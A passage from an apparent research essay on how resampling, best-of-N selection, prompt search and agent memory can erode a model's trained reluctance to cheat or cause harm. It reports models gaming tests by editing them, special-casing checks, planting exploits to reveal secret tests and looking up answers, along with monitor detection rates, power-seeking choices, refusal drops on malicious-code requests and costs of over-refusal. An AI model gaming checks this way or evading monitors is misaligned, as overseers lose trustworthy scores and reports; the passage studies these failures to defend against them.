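Shortcuts therefore make up $a/s$, or 32%, of the accepted outputs. The loop returns something within $N$ tries with probability $1-(1-s)^N$, so the chance that a task ends in a shortcut is

$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

Iyengar derives this formula for the chance that a system submits a correct answer, and the same algebra gives $S_N$, the chance that it submits a shortcut. $S_N$ is just under 1% with one try, 8% with up to ten and 31% with up to 100. The system's behaviour erodes even though the prompt stays the same and the model is no more likely to take a shortcut on any one attempt.

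The amplification depends heavily on how well honest work does, as the next table shows for the same 1% shortcut rate.

| Honest attempts that pass | Shortcuts among accepted outputs | Tasks ending in a shortcut, up to 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 62% |
| 2% | 32% | 31% |
| 20% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 60% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

The filter has little effect on tasks the model can usually do honestly, because an honest attempt passes almost immediately, but when a task is impossible, every accepted output is a shortcut. A developer who measures the shortcut rate on easy tasks would therefore miss most of the effect. The section on whether reluctance lowers task scores covers how often real models take shortcuts.

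Improving the verifier helps more than limiting the number of tries. If the tests let through 5% of shortcuts rather than 95%, the share of shortcuts among accepted outputs falls from 32% to 2.5%. The odds that an accepted output is a shortcut are the odds before filtering, 1 to 99, times the ratio of the shortcuts' pass rate to that of other outputs. Better tests lower that ratio from 47.5 to 2.5.

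Keeping only outputs that pass the tests can also select against asking questions. Suppose a model stops to ask a question in 90% of its attempts, goes ahead in the other 10%, and passes the tests in half of those. If a question counts as a failure, every accepted output comes from an attempt in which the model didn't ask. With up to 20 attempts per task, the loop returns an accepted output on 64% of tasks. The user never sees the questions, because the loop discards them as failed attempts.

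### Imperfect verifiers

A pass filter wouldn't amplify shortcuts if its verifier never accepted a wrong answer. Proof checkers come close to this standard, but most tests don't. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code. For 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, the tests rejected at least one solution listed as correct. One of the school mathematics problems had a wrong reference answer, and it was the only problem in that set for which Llama-3-70B-Instruct never matched the reference answer in 10,000 attempts.

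A verifier that accepts a wrong solution is worse than one that rejects a correct solution, because more sampling can't fix the first error, while the second mainly wastes attempts. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks that each have an extended version with many more tests. They treated the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests as the truth, so a false positive is a program that passes the original tests but fails the extended ones.

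Even with unlimited samples, resampling cannot raise accuracy above the share of accepted programs that are correct. Weaker models produced false positives at higher rates, so this limit was lower for them, and for some it was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt.

False positives also became more common as the number of attempts grew, even though each attempt is independent of the last. This is because easy tasks drop out after a few attempts, and on the hard tasks that remain, a passing program is more likely to be wrong. Similarly, the tasks that take the most tries to get through the pass filter are those where honest work rarely passes, so shortcuts make up a larger share of the passing samples.

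Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each false positive a penalty. When the penalty was 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computation was free. When the penalty was high enough, the best number was zero. Some models' false positive rates rose much more slowly than others', and the researchers could not explain why.

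These false positives were mostly not cheating. Stroebl and colleagues read ten closely and found faulty logic, unusual inputs that the program didn't handle, and slow code. The study is therefore good evidence that resampling amplifies whatever the tests overlook, but little evidence of how often that would be a deliberate shortcut. A related result is more relevant to trained values. When the prompt asked for a certain style, such as a naming convention, false positives followed it less often than correct programs did. The tests didn't check style, so programs that ignored this part of the instructions could pass.

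Adding more judges may not help, because they may all make the same mistake. If a shortcut convinces most judges, a majority vote will still accept it. In data that Iyengar analysed, at least six of eight language-model judges accepted a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems. He proves that, given enough samples, a majority vote makes accepted answers less reliable whenever it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. Real judges met this condition on the mathematics problems but not on a set of graduate-level science questions.

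A system may also rank attempts and return the one with the highest score, as best-of-N sampling does in its basic form. If a shortcut passes every test while honest work passes only some, the system returns a shortcut whenever the samples include one. With a 1% shortcut rate and 100 samples, that happens on 63% of tasks, twice as often as with the pass filter.

### The N-fold limit

No verifier can push this further, however badly designed it is. The system returns one of its $N$ samples, so it can return a lapse only if at least one sample contains a lapse. If each sample has a probability $p$ of doing so, then

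$$P(\text{returned output is a lapse}) \;\le\; 1-(1-p)^N \;\le\; Np .$$

Best-of-N sampling can therefore make any kind of output at most $N$ times as likely. A lapse that occurs once in a million samples occurs at most once in 10,000 requests when $N$ is 100. That may reassure a single user, but a company that handles a billion requests could see up to 100,000 lapses, compared with the 1,000 expected from one sample per request.

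Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give an exact formula that leads to the same limit. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability of output $y$ in a single sample, $F(y)$ the probability that a sample scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores lower. If no two outputs have the same score, the system returns $y$ with probability

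$$\pi^{(N)}(y) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N .$$

The best of $N$ samples is $y$ if all of them score no higher than $y$ but not all of them score lower. Since $F(y) - F^-(y) = \pi(y)$, factoring the difference of powers gives

$$\pi^{(N)}(y) = \pi(y)\sum_{j=0}^{N-1} F(y)^{j}\,F^-(y)^{N-1-j} \;\le\; N\,\pi(y),$$

because each of the $N$ terms in the sum is at most 1.

Researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far a search has moved a model from its original behaviour. It is the logarithm of the factor by which selection multiplies an output's probability, averaged over the outputs the system returns. Beirami and colleagues proved that for best-of-N sampling the divergence is at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which many earlier papers had given as its exact value. For example, if a model has two equally likely outputs, selection can at most double the probability of the better one,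 so the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases.

At $N = 100$, the upper limit on the divergence is 3.6 nats (units of natural logarithm), which means outputs become about 37 times as likely on a geometric average. Beirami and colleagues note that researchers want a small divergence because it implies that the model has largely kept its capabilities. A small divergence doesn't guarantee that the system has kept a particular reluctance. Raising a lapse from 1% to 31% of outputs, as the pass filter did, requires a divergence of only about 0.8 nats.

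The limit also covers agents whose attempts have real effects, though for a different reason. If an agent deletes a user's files in one attempt, the files are gone even if the system returns another attempt. The chance of at least one deletion in $N$ attempts is therefore $1-(1-p)^N$, whichever attempt the verifier selects. Running every attempt on a separate copy of the files removes this risk and leaves only the effect of selection.

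### Why prompt search has no such limit

The N-fold limit relies on every sample coming from the same distribution. A new prompt changes that distribution and can change the probability of a lapse by any factor. Suppose a model special-cases the tests in 1 of 10,000 attempts under its original prompt, and in 9 of 10 under another. A search that compares these two prompts and keeps the second makes the shortcut 9,000 times as likely. Under the original prompt, it would take about 23,000 samples to have a 90% chance of seeing the shortcut at least once.

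A weaker limit still applies if a search draws $N$ candidate prompts independently from a fixed source and deploys one of them. The chosen prompt's lapse rate can't exceed the sum of the candidates' rates, so its expected value is at most $N$ times the source's average rate. But this limit is relative to the average candidate, not the original prompt, and an optimizer's candidates may have a higher average lapse rate than the original.

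The limit also weakens with every round. If the optimizer's rewriting doesn't change lapses on average, and each round keeps one of ten candidates, the limit is a factor of 10 after one round and a million after six. These are worst cases, which assume the search always picks the candidate with the most lapses. Whether it tends to do so depends on the covariance between score and reluctance in the Price equation, which the number of candidates doesn't determine.

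The power laws describe repeated sampling with a fixed prompt, so a coverage curve for the original prompt can't predict how often the model will lapse under an optimized one. Brown and colleagues made every attempt with the same prompt and settings. Kazdan and colleagues assume that the chance of success on each problem stays fixed, and they exclude methods that learn from earlier attempts, such as repairing code after reading the error messages. Prompt optimizers such as GEPA also learn from earlier attempts. A new prompt may help on some tasks and not others, which would change the density near zero and therefore the exponent.

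Sampling could, however, turn up rare behaviours that a prompt optimizer then reinforces. If the model takes a shortcut in one run in 100 during optimization and that run scores well, the optimizer may write the shortcut into the next prompt, as GEPA did when Biddulph and Carroll rewarded shortcuts. The shortcut could then become the model's usual approach, whereas sampling alone would have kept it at 1% per attempt.

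### Forecasting rare behaviour across many prompts

A developer might still want to know how bad the worst prompt in a large collection is likely to be. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate this from a small sample of prompts. They call the chance that a given prompt produces a certain behaviour its elicitation probability. This number is more informative than a record of failures, because two prompts that have produced only safe outputs so far may have elicitation probabilities as different as 1 in 100 and 1 in a billion.

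Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that for large $n$, it often follows

$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-\gamma},$$

with positive constants $C$ and $\gamma$. The form comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. To fit the constants, they use only the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the sample.

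For example, suppose one prompt in 100 produces the behaviour with a probability above 0.034%, and one in 1,000 with a probability above 0.25%. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are about 8 and 6, so each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies the negative logarithm by 0.75. The forecast probability is then 1.1% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 3.4% for the worst in 100,000. A developer who tested 1,000 prompts once each might never see the behaviour, while the worst prompt among 100,000 would produce it about once in 30 uses.

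One experiment by Jones and colleagues resembles a prompt search without the selection. They had a language model write 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs, such as sales or medical assistance, and different personalities. None of the prompts was meant to cause harm. Under each prompt, they asked Claude questions with two options and measured the probability that it chose the one that involved seeking power, avoiding being switched off, or copying itself or important information elsewhere.

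One method uses samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of the misaligned option among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Its average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method that assumes a log-normal distribution. In the harder cases, where no prompt in the sample had made the misaligned option more likely than not, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, respectively. Both methods also forecast what fraction of prompts would make that option the likelier one. The first method's forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method.

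The experiment supports the premise that ordinary differences between prompts can change how often a model shows a trained value, and that a few prompts can be much worse than the rest. But the questions were artificial, and Jones and colleagues warn that answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does in open-ended work. The forecasts can also be sensitive to which prompts are sampled, because they use only ten of those prompts.

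The method assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. A prompt optimizer violates this assumption because it changes its proposals in response to the scores. The winning prompt may be among the worst for trained reluctance, among the best, or average. Jones and colleagues discuss optimizing prompts to find rare behaviours as an alternative to forecasting. They point out that this can find lapses too rare to occur in practice, and can also miss lapses if the optimizer searches the wrong prompts.

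Once a search is finished, only one prompt will go into use, so the developer can sample it directly in situations that call for the reluctance, which is easier than forecasting its lapse rate. If 3,000 independent samples in one such situation contain no lapse, the lapse rate there is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. Running the same test on the original prompt lets the developer compare the two prompts, which a coverage curve can't do.

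## Whether reluctance costs task score

A search for high scores can select against a trained reluctance only if the model is less reluctant in some of the contexts searched than in others, and scores higher in those contexts. Experiments on models from 2025 and 2026 show that some prompts greatly change a model's reluctance. Whether reluctance lowers the score depends mostly on the tasks and on how cheating is scored.

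### Telling a model that only the goal matters

*MANAGERBENCH* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) asks language models to act as managers and choose between two actions. One action achieves the operational goal but harms people, such as a farming plan that meets its efficiency target but injures some workers. The other harms nobody but does worse on the goal. The scenarios add pressure, for example by describing the harm as rare and hard to trace or by mentioning that competitors already accept it.

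A control set replaces the people with cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture, so a sensible manager would choose the action that achieves the goal. Simhi and colleagues report how often the model picks the harmless action in 1,428 human-harm scenarios (harm avoidance) and how often it picks the action that achieves the goal in 1,012 control scenarios.

They then added two sentences to the instructions: "Make sure that you achieve your goal. Nothing else matters." The table shows the results before and after.

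| Model | Harm avoidance | Goal chosen when only objects are at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% → 0.7% | 84.6% → 99.3% |
| GPT-4o | 44.1% → 9.5% | 97.3% → 99.7% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 88.7% → 79.3% | 41.5% → 49.6% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 87.5% → 76.4% | 44.1% → 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.9% → 89.6% | 12.9% → 9.9% |

Gemini's harm avoidance fell by 55 points, GPT-5's by 9 and 11, and Sonnet 4's by 6. The models could still recognise harm, since their ratings of which action was worse broadly matched human annotators' ratings. The instruction seems to have changed their priorities.

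This is strong evidence that reluctance can vary with the prompt, but "nothing else matters" comes close to permitting harm, so a model that complies is partly just following instructions. The results stayed consistent when Simhi and colleagues paraphrased the prompts, so a search that only rephrases a prompt may find little variation in reluctance to select from.

The control set also suggests how a search could select such an instruction without testing any scenario in which people get hurt. Suppose the score counts only how often the model achieves its goal when objects are at risk. The two sentences raised this score in seven of the eight model configurations that Simhi and colleagues tested, so a search would keep them, and harm avoidance would fall as a side effect. With Sonnet 4 the score fell by 3 points, so a search would reject them. This evidence covers only one instruction, tested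 on two-option questions, and a real agent could often find a third option.

### How prompts and scaffolds change cheating

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured models' reluctance to cheat on coding tasks. They altered the tests to contradict the task description. For example, if the correct answer for some input is 2, the altered test may require 3. The model can see the tests, and its instructions give priority to the description. It can pass only by cheating, so its pass rate is its cheating rate.

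The benchmark has 349 real software problems from SWE-bench and 103 hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Each comes in two versions, one where the tests contain a single wrong expected value and one where two tests contradict each other. In the version with the wrong value, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench problems and 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems. Some models cheated mainly by editing the tests, which the instructions forbade. GPT-5 also used subtler methods, such as creating an object that counts as equal to any text, so that two contradictory checks both pass.

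Zhong and colleagues then varied the context, and measured both cheating on impossible tasks and success on the original ones.

| Change to the context | Cheating on impossible tasks | Success on original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest prompt instead of a loose one (GPT-5, programming) | 92% → 1% | No significant change |
| Hiding the tests (software) | Falls to nearly zero | Falls |
| Letting the model stop and flag a faulty task (GPT-5, software) | 54% → 9% | Falls slightly |
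| Allowing several submissions (average of all models, software) | 33% → 38% | 80% → 83% |
| Fuller scaffold with more tools (software) | Rises | Rises |

The loosest prompt asks the model to implement the function and pass all tests, while the strictest tells it to stop and explain if the tests are flawed. Switching from the loosest to the strictest prompt cut o3's cheating rate from more than 85% to 33%. On the software problems, GPT-5 cheated in 54% of cases under a strict prompt and 66% under a looser one, and Claude Opus 4.1 cheated in 50% and 55%.

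In four of the five rows, cheating and success on the original tasks move in the same direction. A search over these features would tend to choose the fuller scaffold and several submissions, and to reject hidden tests and the option to stop. The selection argument depends on this negative relation between reluctance and score, but the relation does not always hold. On the programming problems, the fuller scaffold made most models cheat more, even where it lowered their success on the original problems.

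Cheating and competence may rise together because cheating takes skill. Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones, the opposite of what they expected. They suggest that a model may have to understand a large codebase even to take a shortcut in it. Some of the success on the original tasks was also cheating. The researchers read some of the successful runs that a monitoring model had flagged, and most were real cases of test editing or special-casing.

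The prompt results suggest that a search would favor cheating less, since the loose prompts didn't significantly raise scores on the original problems. But with only about 100 problems, the comparison could easily miss a difference of several points, and a search keeps the highest-scoring prompt whether or not its lead is significant.

A few faulty tests could also give a loose prompt the lead. If a share $f$ of the tasks have visible tests that contradict the description, moving GPT-5 from the strictest prompt to a loose one raises its score by about $0.91f$, or 4.6 points when $f$ is 5%. Real benchmarks contain faulty tests, as Brown and colleagues found in CodeContests, but a model can special-case only the tests it can see or guess.

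More recent benchmarks suggest that newer models still have this problem. *CheatBench* (2026) plants clues that lead to a reference answer and records whether agents find and use them. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash found more clues than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did, and used more of those they found. In *ProgramBench* (2026), agents must rebuild whole programs from scratch. With internet access, the three stronger models cheated on 20–36% of tasks, according to a panel of nine language-model judges. They mostly looked up the original source code, although the system prompt prohibited cheating. Honest work rarely succeeds on these tasks. In the benchmark's main setting, the best model passed at least 95% of the tests on only 3% of tasks.

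### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

A model's measured score can depend more on how cheating attempts are scored than on the model's ability. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests.

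| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is far outside the range where its tasks give reliable results, and other evidence led METR to believe the model was not significantly ahead of its competitors in software and research tasks. Still, if a search counted cheating as success, selecting for cheating could have raised scores a great deal.

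An invented example shows what a search would select under each rule. Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy tasks, which a model passes 90% of the time when it works honestly, and 50 hard tasks, which it passes 10% of the time when it works honestly. Under an honest prompt, the model passes 45 easy tasks and 5 hard ones. Under a second prompt, it cheats successfully on 40 hard tasks and works honestly on the other 10 hard tasks and all 50 easy ones, passing 46 of those 60.

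| Treatment of cheating attempts | Honest prompt | Cheating prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 50% | 46% |
| Discard | 50% | 77% |
| Count as successes | 50% | 86% |

Discarding cheating attempts raises the score of a prompt that makes the model cheat on tasks it would otherwise fail, because those tasks disappear from the average. METR ran into a similar problem when discarding cheating attempts left it with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

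Counting cheating as failure favours the honest prompt only if the evaluator catches enough of the cheating. If a share $m$ goes undetected, the cheating prompt scores $46 + 40m$, which exceeds the honest prompt's 50 once $m$ is above 10%. The monitoring models that Zhong and colleagues tested caught 86–89% of cheating on the programming problems and 42–65% on the software problems. The cheating prompt would win by about a point at the detection rates for the programming problems, and by 10 to 19 points at those for the software problems. A search would also tend to favour the kinds of cheating that the monitor misses.

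### The cost of caution and refusal

A model can lose all credit for a task by asking for clarification. *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 570 long tasks in which an agent uses simulated tools. In one task, a user wants theatre tickets for "the product leads", paid for with "the card we used last time". The agent finds three groups of product leads and three saved cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked a group of four and charged $2,400 to a card labelled "CEO Office". Gemini 3 Pro stopped and asked which group, card and date the user meant. If the score checked only for a confirmed booking, Sonnet would pass and Gemini would fail.

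On ambiguous tasks like this one, the models acted safely in only 7.35% of runs on average, so most of them have little of this reluctance for a search to remove, at least in this scaffold. The rate may depend on how the scaffold presents its tools. When Chen and colleagues bundled the tools into reusable skills, GPT-5.1's rate of safe runs rose from 10% to 70% on ambiguous tasks, but fell from 70% to 10% on tasks where following instructions literally defeats the user's purpose. These figures are rough because each rests on at most ten cases.

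Chen and colleagues also tested whether a cautious prompt interferes with ordinary work. They adapted 56 cases to remove the safety risk and compared the original system prompt with one that warns about common attacks.

| Model | Original prompt | Safety-aware prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.4% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.1% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 44.6% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.7% | 64.3% |

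With the cautious prompt, the two Llama models completed five and three fewer of the 56 tasks, the smaller Qwen model completed the same number, and the larger Qwen model completed two more. A search on these tasks would reject the cautious prompt for both Llama models and keep it for the larger Qwen model, though differences this small could be chance. On 20 tasks from another benchmark, MCP-Bench, the changes ranged from −0.028 to +0.016, from starting scores between 0.47 and 0.65.

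This is good evidence against the idea that safety instructions always lower the score. It is weaker evidence about how much asking for confirmation lowers it, because the researchers had removed the risks that would justify a pause. They also had a prompt that tells the agent to stop for confirmation when a task is ambiguous, but the comparison used the prompt about attacks.

Refusals can lower scores even on legitimate work. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) asks models to reason about laboratory procedures and gives refusals zero points. Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 106 of 1,490 requests, or 7.1%. If it had matched the best model's average score on those requests, its overall score would have risen by about 4 points. Claude Opus 5 and the three GPT-5.6 models refused nothing, so a search could not raise their scores on this benchmark by reducing refusals.

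*Relay-Bench* (2026), which tests chains of reasoning across several subjects, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused every encoded problem in one subset. It attributes the refusals to overly cautious safeguards, which may be separate from the model's own reluctance. Removing the refusals might have raised the model's score only slightly, because GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved only one of the seven problems in that group.

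Reluctance to guess may have lowered Opus 4.7's score more. The benchmark gives no credit for abstaining, and the model returned the fewest usable answers, only one of which was wrong. Since a wrong answer scores no worse than no answer, a search on this benchmark would favour prompts that make a model guess.

### Comparing models with and without their safety training

Another way to estimate how much reluctance lowers task score is to weaken a model's refusals and see whether it does better. David and Gervais (2026), in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, compared four open models with versions that other developers had modified to refuse less. The agents worked on 30 authorised security tasks in a sandbox, such as locating a vulnerability or checking whether an attacker could reach it. Each version attempted every task five times. As a control, the agents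 also did 12 ordinary coding tasks. The table gives success rates.

| Model | Security, original | Security, modified | Coding, original | Coding, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% | 14.0% | 0.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% | 10.7% | 0.0% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |

David and Gervais reject the conclusion that safety training specifically impaired security work, even though the original Gemma 31B model scored far below the modified version on security tasks. The original never refused a security task, and it lagged even further behind on ordinary coding, where there was nothing to refuse. The modified version also named the relevant parts of the code more often, which suggests that the two versions differed in general ability or in how well they worked with the scaffold. The modified Llama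 did worse than the original, mainly because it failed to use the tools correctly.

They also changed the prompt for the original 31B model. The model had no successes in 150 runs when told that the work was authorised and defensive. It had one with a prompt designed to suppress refusals, the same number as with the standard prompt. If reluctance had been holding the model back, at least one of these changes should have helped. However, the tasks were very hard for all the models, so a small reduction in score could have gone unnoticed.

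### Which tasks make reluctance expensive

These results suggest a rough ordering of tasks by how much a reluctance costs when it comes into play.

| Tasks in the score | Reluctance | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that the model can solve honestly, with sound tests | To cheat | Nothing |
| Clear, harmless tasks | To refuse or ask less | Nothing, unless the model is cautious by mistake |
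| Legitimate work that resembles something dangerous | To help | Everything on the tasks it refuses, usually a few points overall |
| Exams with no penalty for wrong answers | To guess | The chance of guessing correctly |
| Ambiguous tasks with nobody to answer questions | To act without asking | Nearly everything |
| Impossible or very hard tasks with tests the model can game | To cheat | Everything, or nearly everything |

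The effect on the average score also depends on how many of the benchmark's tasks reward cheating. If 2 tasks in 100 do, a cheating prompt gains 2 points, which random variation between runs can easily outweigh. If 20 do, it gains 20 points, and the search will nearly always select it. A developer can therefore estimate how strongly a search will select against a reluctance by checking the tasks beforehand. This won't reveal side effects, such as the one that Simhi and colleagues' control scenarios suggest.

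### How capability evaluators treat refusals and cheating

Capability evaluators deliberately seek high scores because they want to know what a model could do under favourable conditions. They try to avoid refusals, which hide what the model can do. For its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final model, a "railfree" version that presumably had fewer safeguards, and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. The tests focused on capabilities rather than alignment.

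Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, so METR's standard method counts it as failure. METR also thinks the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. An evaluator comparing scaffolds under this rule has a reason to prefer one that discourages cheating, if it leads the model to attempt the task honestly. Zhong and colleagues rewrote their prompts extensively to minimise cheating before taking their main measurements.

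Evaluators thus protect a model's reluctance to cheat but try to get around its refusals. Both choices make sense for measuring capability, but a scaffold that suits an evaluation may not suit a product. Simhi and colleagues marked a model wrong if it refused to choose between the two actions, because a safe action was always available. An agent in a real company may have good reason to reject both options and consult a person, and a scaffold tuned to the benchmark would discourage that.

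### Measuring the correlation in a real search

None of these experiments measured how score and reluctance vary together across the candidates in an actual search. Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts they wrote themselves, and Simhi and colleagues compared a prompt with and without one instruction.

To test whether reluctance lowers task score, a developer could run an ordinary search for task success and keep every candidate, as Gong and colleagues' proposal also requires. The developer would then test each candidate on new tasks of the same kind, since the winner's original score is partly luck. Each candidate would also face staged situations that call for reluctance, such as harmful requests, ambiguous tasks with a destructive step, and impossible coding problems. The developer would correlate each kind of reluctance with task score separately, because a search could strengthen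 one kind and weaken another.

A single search of typical length would give only a rough answer. With 60 independent candidates, an observed correlation of −0.3 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.51 to −0.05. The true uncertainty is larger, because candidates that descend from the same prompt resemble each other.

Noise in the reluctance test weakens the measured correlation, just as noise in the score does. If a developer tests a candidate on 100 harmful requests and it refuses about 90% of them, the measured refusal rate has a standard error of 3 percentage points. If the candidates' true rates also have a standard deviation of 3 points, half of the measured variance is noise, and a true correlation of −0.3 will appear as about −0.21. Using 900 requests per candidate would reduce the standard error to 1 point and bring the expected correlation to −0.28.

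The developer should calculate each correlation twice, once with the score that the search used and once with detected cheating counted as failure. If the correlation is negative only with the original score, the less reluctant candidates scored higher because they cheated, and better tests would remove most of the pressure against reluctance. If it is negative with both scores, either reluctance is reducing the number of tasks the model completes without cheating, or the monitor is missing some of the cheating.

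## Safety measured before and after optimization for tasks

The most direct way to test whether ordinary optimization weakens a trained reluctance is to measure a system's safety before and after optimizing it for a harmless task. Shao and colleagues did this in experiments they presented at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. Refusals fell sharply both after a search over workflows and after agents built up memories of past work. These comparisons show that the new context makes the model less reluctant, but not that choosing by score caused the drop, since any longer scaffold or added text might have had the same effect.

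### A workflow optimized on programming exercises

Shao and colleagues ran AFlow for 20 rounds on part of HumanEval, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the model inside the workflow. The search began with a single call to the model. The winning workflow, described earlier, makes three attempts and has the model choose one. Accuracy on the validation problems rose from 81.6% to 93.3%.

They then gave the first and last workflows the 160 requests for malicious code, such as ransomware and spyware, in the RedCode-Gen benchmark. GPT-4o judged the answers, and an answer counted as a refusal if it clearly declined and contained no code. The table shows the percentages and the number of requests used to calculate each one. The last row shows the results of an attempted repair, in which the model also had to avoid unsafe or harmful answers when choosing among the three.

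| Workflow | Refused | Carried out | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 36.3% (58) | 54.4% (87) | 9.4% (15) |
| After AFlow | 5.6% (9) | 83.1% (133) | 11.3% (18) |
| After AFlow, with safety instruction | 13.1% (21) | 77.5% (124) | 9.4% (15) |

The optimized workflow refused 49 fewer requests and carried out 46 more, while the number of answers that did neither barely changed. The simplest reading is that the system now carries out requests it used to refuse, since greater competence would mainly have reduced failed attempts.

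Qwen2.5-72B already carried out more than half of the requests in a single call, so the result may not apply to a model that refuses nearly everything on this benchmark.

### Whether choosing among three attempts explains the drop

Shao and colleagues blame the step that chooses among the attempts. In their example, the model makes three attempts at a requested program that sends spam from a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Two only simulate contact with the server that controls the botnet, by printing a message. The third opens a real connection, and the model chooses it as the more detailed and consistent solution. All three attempts had already complied with the request, so the example shows how the choice can make a harmful answer worse, but it doesn't show how the choice could turn a refusal into compliance.

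A refusal could disappear in a similar way if the model prefers any answer with code to an answer without it. We can calculate how far this could lower the refusal rate. Let $p_x$ be the chance that a single attempt refuses request $x$, and suppose that attempts in the new workflow refuse as often as the single call did. When all three attempts refuse, the workflow has nothing else to choose. Its refusal rate is therefore at least

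$$\operatorname{E}[p_x^3] \;\ge\; (\operatorname{E}[p_x])^3 = 0.363^3 \approx 4.8\% .$$

The measured rate of 5.6% is just above this minimum. For choosing among attempts to lower the rate that far by itself, the model would have to be about equally likely to refuse every request, and nearly every refusal would have to be discarded when another attempt did not refuse. If the model instead refused a quarter of the requests 90% of the time and the rest 18% of the time, the average would still be about 36%, but all three attempts would be refusals for 19% of requests. Shao and colleagues also used a low randomness setting, which makes three attempts at the same request more likely to agree.

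The choice therefore probably explains only part of the drop. AFlow can also change the prompts, so the model may have refused less often in individual attempts than in the single call.

The results of the repair suggest the same thing. It restored only 12 of the 49 lost refusals, and it could restore a refusal only if at least one of the three attempts had refused. Either the model often ignored the instruction or most sets of attempts contained no refusal, and counting refusals among the individual attempts would show which. Shao and colleagues call the repair a patch because a person has to find the step that causes the harm before writing the instruction, and the next search may produce a different structure.

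### Memories of successful repairs

The largest drop in refusals came from SE-Agent, a coding agent that draws strategies from records of its past attempts. Shao and colleagues ran it with Qwen3-Coder-480B for three rounds on 50 software problems from SWE-bench Verified, and the share of problems it solved rose from 46% to 60%. They then added the strategies and memories to its context and gave it the RedCode-Gen requests.

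| Context | Refused | Carried out | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 99.4% (159) | 0.6% (1) | 0% (0) |
| Memory from three rounds | 54.4% (87) | 20.6% (33) | 25.0% (40) |
| Same memory, marked as reference only | 66.9% (107) | 13.1% (21) | 20.0% (32) |

This model had a high refusal rate at first, so weak safety training is a less plausible explanation for the result than it is for Qwen2.5-72B. The system stopped refusing 72 requests, but more than half of these led to code that didn't count as a successful attack. A developer who looked only at successful attacks would therefore underestimate how far refusals had fallen.

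The wording around the memories also changed. The original system prompt described the model only as a helpful coding assistant. The later one added that the model could learn from previous successful tasks and use their strategies to complete the current one. Some of the drop may come from this encouragement rather than from the memories' content. Running the same prompt with memories of failed tasks, or with ordinary coding advice written by a person, would help separate the two effects.

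To repair this, Shao and colleagues told the model to treat the memories as reference only and to decide independently. This restored 20 of the 72 lost refusals, and the agent still solved 60% of the 50 software problems, so the extra reluctance did not measurably reduce its performance on them. A search that scored the two prompts on these problems would therefore not have favored the less reluctant one.

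A second memory experiment allows a rough comparison with AFlow on the same model. Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B the memory mechanism of AgentNet, which stores successful and failed runs and retrieves relevant ones, and let it build up experience on HumanEval. On RedCode-Gen, its refusal rate fell from 46.3% to 11.9%, and its attack success rate rose from 53.1% to 75.0%. They conclude that the model is more susceptible to workflow optimization than to memory, and its attack success rate did rise more with AFlow (29 points) than with memory (22 points). But the model lost about as many refusals when it accumulated memories (55) as when AFlow chose among workflows by score (49).

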